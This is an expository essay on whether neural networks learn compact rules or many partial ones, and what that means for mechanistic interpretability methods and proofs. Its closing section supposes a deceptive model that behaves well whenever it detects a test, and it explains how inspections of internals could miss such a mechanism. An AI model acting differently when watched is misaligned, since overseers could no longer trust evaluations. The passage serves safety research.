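Neither theorem implies that the model is compact. In the environment with 20 states and five actions, a complete model is a table of 2,000 probabilities, and there may be no short rule that generates them. The agent also may not store the model in one place. The betting agent, for example, could have a list of 1,000 separate bets, one for each value of q to three decimal places. No entry in the list would contain p, but an experimenter could still work out that p is about 0.8 from the value of q at which the bets change. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem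 shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

Limited storage is a better reason to expect some compactness. If an environment has 20 on-off variables, and an experimenter can leave each one alone, force it on or force it off, there are about 3.5 billion possible interventions. A network with a few million parameters could not store a separate decision for each. To perform well under all of them, it would have to apply the same rules to many interventions, though it might still need thousands of rules.

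### Wrong rules and wide coverage

Compactness does not guarantee robustness either. Suppose someone uses the two models of falling stones to predict how far a skydiver falls in ten seconds. If air resistance limits her speed to 55 metres per second, she falls about 345 metres. The single rule's prediction is 158 metres too high, while the four segments' prediction is only 61 metres too low. The segments are closer by luck, but the rule's larger error is systematic because it assumes no air resistance in a case where air resistance matters, just as a network that relies on a single shortcut applies it everywhere.

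Using the right physical laws may not be enough to make a model's forecasts the most accurate. The physics-based weather ensemble uses the equations of fluid flow, but AI models still forecast record heat better, partly because the ensemble predicted the most extreme heat records too often. A forecast depends on the model's equations, but also on how accurately its starting conditions match today's weather and how it represents processes too small to simulate.

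A collection of partial rules can become robust by covering more cases. If the second model of the stone had trained on drops of up to 20 seconds, it would have 20 segments and a root-mean-square error of 0.89 metres over the whole range. It would be no closer to the law of falling bodies, but almost nobody would notice. Partial rules can also cover combinations that never occurred in training. If each case has three features with 50 possible values each, and the right answer is the sum of a contribution from each feature, then 150 rules, one for each value of each feature, cover all 125,000 combinations.

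Large language models train on such a broad range of text that many seemingly new tasks may consist of familiar parts. This fits the evidence from epiplexity, which suggested that the data most useful for new tasks require the longest models. Good performance after a shift is therefore evidence of a general rule only if the shift takes the network beyond the cases its partial rules could cover together. The orbital networks could predict positions in new solar systems but predicted forces badly, which suggests that new solar systems were not a large enough change to test for a general rule.

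### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics are a stronger test, because their solutions cannot be in the training data. A model that solves one cannot have retrieved the solution from memory.

When a model writes a long new proof, this also suggests that some of its rules are very general. One wrong step can invalidate a proof, so a model that got each step right 99% of the time and didn't correct its mistakes would complete a 200-step proof only 13% of the time. We would expect a model to reason reliably through many unfamiliar steps if it had learned a few rules of inference that apply everywhere.

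Choosing what to deduce is a different skill from deducing it correctly, and a model could do it with thousands of narrow heuristics, each suited to certain kinds of problem, discarding the attempts that fail. Human mathematicians also rely on a large stock of techniques, and many new proofs combine known techniques. A new proof is therefore strong evidence that a model can go beyond its training examples, but weaker evidence that it does so with compact structure.

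Machine-learning research could provide a similar test. Researchers could ask a model to invent a training method as good as one that people developed recently and that the model has never seen. The model might run many experiments and still fail.

This test resembles Sun and colleagues' storm experiment because the model needs an idea that is missing from what it has learned. The model may have failed because it has many techniques for improving training but no deeper understanding from which to derive a new one. That would fit what Freeborn, borrowing a phrase from other researchers, calls a "jagged frontier", where models outperform people at some hard tasks but fail at others that people find easier.

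But a trained network can fail to invent something for many reasons. A model can try far fewer training methods than mathematical ideas, because testing a method requires expensive experiments, while a mathematical idea can be checked by reasoning alone. The example also uses a human method that succeeded, and most researchers trying to improve training would not have found it either. A model that could solve one in ten such problems would probably fail any single test.

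## What the answer means for interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out a trained network's algorithms from its weights and activations. Its prospects depend on whether training produces a network that works by a few rules or by a great many partial ones. A few rules would give researchers a short explanation to look for, but if there are a great many, researchers may explain every answer they study and still have explained very little of the network.

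### The assumption behind the search

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They call the ideal version the "ur-explanation", an account of how the network gets from input to output in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. When Claude explains how it added 36 and 59, it describes the schoolbook method. This explanation is behaviourally faithful because it gives the right sum, but it is not explanatorily faithful because the model uses a different method.

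A faithful explanation is useless to people who cannot understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore think interpretability relies on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything that matters to how "an intelligence with implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class" behaves. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. An explanatory complexity class would group intelligences by the complexity of what they can explain, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave its definition to later work. They do not argue that the principle is true, but they do argue that interpretability cannot succeed if even the weak form is false.

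The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect a network's behaviour but can't be translated into human terms. People can still understand some unfamiliar concepts. Researchers did not expect Othello-GPT to label discs "mine" and "yours", for example, but they understood the labels as soon as they found them. A single alien concept that mattered to a network's behaviour would refute the strong form of the principle, while refuting the weak form would require such concepts to account for much of the important behaviour.

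In practice, either form would be hard to refute. A failure to translate a concept may only mean that nobody has found the translation yet. And until somebody defines the complexity classes, a defender can say that any network that seems to be a counterexample falls outside the relevant class.

Partial rules raise a different problem. Each may be easy to understand, but there may be too many for one person to get through. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede in a footnote that a network's ur-explanation may sometimes consist of memorised answers or "bags of faulty heuristics". Suppose a model has ten million simple rules and a person needs one minute to understand each. Understanding them all would take about 83 years at 2,000 hours a year, not counting the time needed to work out how they combine. The strong principle allows people as much time as they need, plus memory aids and other tools, so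 it could count this model as understandable. Explanatory optimism could therefore be true of a model that no one will ever understand.

### Code length as a working objective

Interpretability researchers have begun to use description length to choose between explanations. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry, called a feature, represents one recognisable concept. In 2024 Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed treating these explanations as messages and judging them by the minimum description length principle.

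Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features and 50 of them are active for a given word. Naming one feature takes 14 bits, and recording its strength might take another 8, so describing all 50 takes 1,100 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly, at 8 bits each, would take 6,144 bits. The features give a shorter description overall if they reproduce the activations accurately enough that correcting their errors takes few bits.

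Counting only the active features would favor a lookup table. For a billion activation patterns, a dictionary could have one entry per pattern. Each pattern would then activate a single feature, which would take just 30 bits to identify, but the dictionary would be as long as the data. Including the dictionary in the code length penalizes this solution.

The choice of tool also affects what researchers find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that concepts are rarely active and that the network represents them as directions that add together. If the resulting explanation is a long list of separate features, the network may lack a more compact structure, or the tool may be unable to express it.

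### Taking the weights apart

A dictionary of activations describes the results of a network's computations, not the weights that carry them out. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for a short description of the weights instead. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices,

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ,

which they call subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in the activations it receives (v_c) and writes to one direction in its output (u_c). An auxiliary network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token of text. Training adjusts both the subcomponents and the estimates so that as few as possible are important for any token, while the model's predictions stay nearly the same without the rest.

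The predictions have to hold no matter which combination of the unimportant subcomponents is removed. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both might pass as unimportant in a test that only removed them together, but removing just one shifts the output by 5. During training, an adversarial search looks for the combinations whose removal does the most damage.

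This requirement also excludes an explanation that is really a lookup table. Someone who had never looked inside the model could invent a separate set of weights for every training text and declare each set important only for its own text. These sets would reproduce all the model's outputs, but they would fail the stricter test because they would interfere with one another when several were switched on together. Without such a test, researchers could split a general rule into thousands of separate cases and wrongly conclude that the network had memorised them.

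Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method left 9,972 subcomponents in use, and an average of 205 of them (2%) were important for any one token. Specifying which 205 takes about 1,440 bits. Many subcomponents had a recognisable role, such as two that together detect "it" followed by a verb like "is". The researchers also edited one subcomponent by hand, which changed the model's emoticon predictions as intended.

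The simplified models predicted text less well than the original. The last column of this table shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss as each simplified model.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

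The gap was larger in the adversarial test, which searches for a harmful combination of removals. The divergence between the simplified and original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts are therefore essential to the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues think a decomposition could be much more robust, but they do not want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit random interference between parts that really are nearly irrelevant.

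One rule may need several subcomponents, so 9,972 is not a reliable count of the rules in the model. The training objective also penalises subcomponents that are important for many tokens, in order to separate unrelated functions that share a matrix. This penalty favours narrow subcomponents even if the model itself is not organised into narrow parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues also admit that a short description of the weights in use is "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of the computation, which is what they want. The weights interact through non-linear units, so someone could know all 205 subcomponents behind a prediction without knowing how they produced it together. The researchers say they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

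### When a shorter description helps the reader

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, put the whole problem in terms of a two-part code:

L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation).

The first term on the right measures how complex the explanation is, and the second measures how many bits it would take to correct its errors. Scientists usually minimise the sum because they cannot tell which irregularities in their data are noise. An interpretability researcher has the complete network and can measure every error. Gauderis and colleagues therefore recommend setting a maximum error and looking for the simplest explanation within it. The limit applies to each part of the network that the explanation covers, so errors in two parts cannot go unnoticed by cancelling out.

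They then divide the complexity into the number of bits needed to describe the network's parts and connections and the number needed to relate those parts to human concepts. Rewriting a network as an equivalent set of simpler parts improves the explanation only if it removes at least as many bits from the first number as it adds to the second. For example, if a rewrite shortens the description from 10,000 bits to 4,000 but its parts take 7,000 more bits to interpret, the explanation becomes 1,000 bits longer overall.

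Nobody knows how to measure the second quantity directly, since it depends on who is reading. Gauderis and colleagues suggest using a code that gives short descriptions to structures people tend to find readable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. Compressing the network with this code also makes it easier to interpret, if the code reflects what people actually find readable. They add that no such compression will succeed if the network has no simpler interpretation. Failure to compress a network could therefore be some evidence against explanatory optimism, but a search can also fail when a short solution exists, as gradient descent did with parity.

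They also rely on a theorem that every function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into small steps, whose number grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, such as its cube. This excludes the worst case, an exponentially large diagram of a network's parts, but a model made of a million partial rules could easily satisfy the theorem.

### Proofs that reward understanding

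A researcher who understands a network should be able to guarantee its performance without testing it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to measure how well researchers understand a network. Each proof is a calculation on the network's weights that guarantees a minimum accuracy. Where the researchers have no explanation, the calculation has to assume the worst case. A better explanation should therefore give a shorter calculation, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

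In one experiment, 151 small transformers were trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned to pay more attention to larger numbers and to copy whatever they attended to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so for the inputs 7, 12, 30 and 31, about 77% of the attention goes to 31 and nearly all the rest to 30. The networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

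| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Use all of the explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the facts that the network's calculation separates into a few paths and that the order of the numbers hardly matters. Given these facts, if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must be right on the others too. The third proof also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so the proof can treat many small numbers together. It takes a sixteenth as much work as the second but guarantees much less.

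The drop to 70.2% reflects small irregularities that the explanation leaves out and the proof has to treat as harmful, not more mistakes by the networks. In networks where attention followed size more closely, proofs of the same length gave higher guarantees, though the relationship was loose. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

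Proofs can also expose explanations that look complete but are not. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to 100 networks that had learned to combine shuffles of five objects. For about half of them, a proof based on the paper's explanation guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy. For the others it guaranteed nothing, and many of those networks departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. A proof based on Stander and colleagues' rival account, which uses sets of shuffles called cosets, guaranteed nothing for any network. This counts against the coset account as a complete explanation, but the account could still describe the networks roughly, because the proof failed when the idealised and actual networks differed too much.

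Scaling up is difficult because errors accumulate from layer to layer. If each layer can multiply an incoming error by up to K and adds an error of its own of up to δ, the guaranteed limit on the error after layer l is

ε_l = K·ε_{l−1} + δ.

With K = 2 and δ = 0.01, the error limit after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error a single layer adds. In a real network many of these errors would partly cancel, but nobody can assume this in a proof without explaining why it happens. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable explanation.

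Researchers have also had to write a new proof for each task by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features cover many layers at once. The error in these proofs comes mainly from several features often affecting the same neuron together. When training penalised this, keeping a single feature per neuron and token preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered in one layer, compared with 10% without the penalty. The method still gave useful guarantees only within single feed-forward layers, not for the whole of a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories.

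Compact proofs also need an exact definition of a correct answer. The largest of four numbers has one, but good advice does not.

### Training networks to be legible

Developers can train networks that are easier to explain, instead of explaining whatever training produces. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for a concept to be spread over many neurons.

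The researchers devised 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same loss on Python code. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the place where the string ends.

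Understanding a second circuit let the researchers predict a mistake the model would make. To decide whether a list is nested inside another list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. In ten tokens of text, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold between these values separates simple lists from nested ones. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is below the threshold. The researchers predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for simple ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

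At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser made the models more legible but worse at predicting code. Increasing the total size improved both legibility and prediction, but the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and use, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They also tried training a sparse model to match a dense one layer by layer, as a readable substitute, but the results are preliminary.

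Later work suggests that some kinds of sparsity may have smaller drawbacks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits the number of active neurons rather than weights, and reports that a moderate increase in width can compensate for extreme sparsity. Weight sparsity may also make single weights easier to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

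Small circuits are not necessarily general, however. The main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The task uses only nine of them, and the other 32 presumably serve other purposes. A sparse model could have a small circuit for each of thousands of tasks and still be a collection of partial rules.

### Explaining a collection of partial rules

When one rule generates all of a network's answers, an explanation can cover more cases without getting longer. The same rotation formula for modular addition accounts for one entry in the table or all 12,769. When each rule handles only some cases, covering more cases requires explaining more rules, and the number needed rises steeply if many of them apply only rarely. Suppose a model has a million rules and each case uses one of them, with the kth most common rule handling a share of cases proportional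 to 1/k. Explaining the 1,000 most common rules covers 52% of cases, and explaining the 100,000 most common covers only 84%.

A short explanation of such a model therefore has to leave out much of its behaviour, most likely the unusual cases. Finding one mechanism also doesn't rule out others, as Othello-GPT's apparent shortcut for late positions illustrates. Researchers can test for others by removing the known mechanism and seeing whether the correct answers disappear. But an experiment on ordinary inputs will not reveal a mechanism that operates only on rare ones.

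Understanding a model requires knowing how its rules combine as well as what each rule does. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) distinguish structural coverage (explaining every part of a model) from compositional coverage (explaining how the parts combine). Suppose one part of a medical model calculates a risk factor of 2 from a patient's age, and another calculates a factor of 3 from blood pressure. The total risk is 5 if the model adds the factors and 6 if it multiplies them, and explaining each part separately does not show which it does. A model with ten thousand parts has about 50 million pairs of parts, and although most pairs may never interact, researchers would have to find out which ones do.

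Some researchers would reply that nobody needs to explain a whole model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right level of detail depends on what the explanation is for, and that steering a model may require less precision than guaranteeing its safety. A hospital that wants to know why a network diagnosed pneumonia can test whether the diagnosis depends on the metal token in the X-ray. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only on the kind of data relevant to an investigation, which could take much less work.

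This works well for questions about particular answers, and a collection of partial rules may make those questions easier to answer, because few rules apply to any one case. The approach works less well when investigators don't know which inputs will matter, because they have to choose what to study by guessing how people will use the model, and they may guess wrong.

Another option is to accept a partial explanation and state how much it leaves out. Merry and colleagues propose reporting both how much of a model is explainable and how much somebody has explained, to show how much work remains. Compact proofs instead provide a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and parameter decomposition measures the loss in predictive performance. These numbers are much more informative than a convincing diagram of one circuit. But an average does not show where the errors fall, and a proof that a network is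 right at least 70% of the time does not show which inputs make up the other 30%.

Researchers could also explain the training process instead of the trained network. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of learning that describes broad statistical features of networks and leaves out most of their detail. One training procedure can produce millions of different rules, so the theory could be short even if no trained network has a short description. The theory might predict when training will produce a compact algorithm, which would help researchers decide where to look for one.

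A theory of this kind would not identify the rules in any particular model. D'Amour and colleagues found that two networks that differ only in their random starting weights can behave differently in new conditions. A theory that predicts average behaviour could be right about both networks without predicting which one will fail. Simon and colleagues present their proposal as a complement to mechanistic interpretability, and compare the two to physics and biology.

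### Safety claims that rest on a model's internals

Developers hope that looking inside models will reveal dangers that ordinary testing misses. For example, a deceptive model might behave well whenever it detects a test. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow, and that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding "may fail unexpectedly".

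Partial understanding can be enough to show that a model contains a particular mechanism. If researchers find a component that detects when the model is being tested, and switching it off changes the model's behaviour in tests, they have good evidence of a problem even if they have explained nothing else. It is much harder to show that a model contains no such mechanism. Suppose an inspector examines a random 1,000 of the 9,972 subcomponents in Bushnaq and colleagues' model and finds nothing suspicious. If exactly one subcomponent were dangerous, the inspector would have had about a 90% chance of missing it. Harmful behaviour could also come from several parts that look harmless separately.

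Measures of average error are unlikely to reveal that an explanation has left out a rare but dangerous rule. Suppose such a rule affects one token in ten million and changes the loss on that token by 10. Omitting it raises the average loss by only 0.000001. The smallest gap between the original model and its simplified versions was 0.01, which is ten thousand times larger. An explanation could therefore score well and still miss the one behaviour a safety inspector was looking for. Adversarial tests are better suited because they search for the worst case, but the parameter decomposition did badly on them.

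Compact structure would make models easier to inspect. If researchers could show that one mechanism produced all of a model's answers in some domain, they could predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs, as Gao and colleagues did for long lists. If the model instead relies on partial rules, an unfamiliar input may activate some that nobody has examined. The definition of explanatory faithfulness reflects this limit by covering only a stated range of data, and a safety claim based on an explanation needs the same restriction.

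Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that people usually interact with a system that combines a model with other software, such as search tools, stored notes or other models. Even a complete and accurate account of how the model chooses its next token may not explain what the whole system does over several hours.

Some models are small enough to explain completely. Merry and colleagues fully explain PREDICT, a statistical model that doctors in New Zealand use to estimate patients' risk of cardiovascular disease. Even this explanation establishes only how PREDICT calculates the risk. To find out whether the estimates are right for a particular group of patients, doctors must compare them with what happens to those patients.
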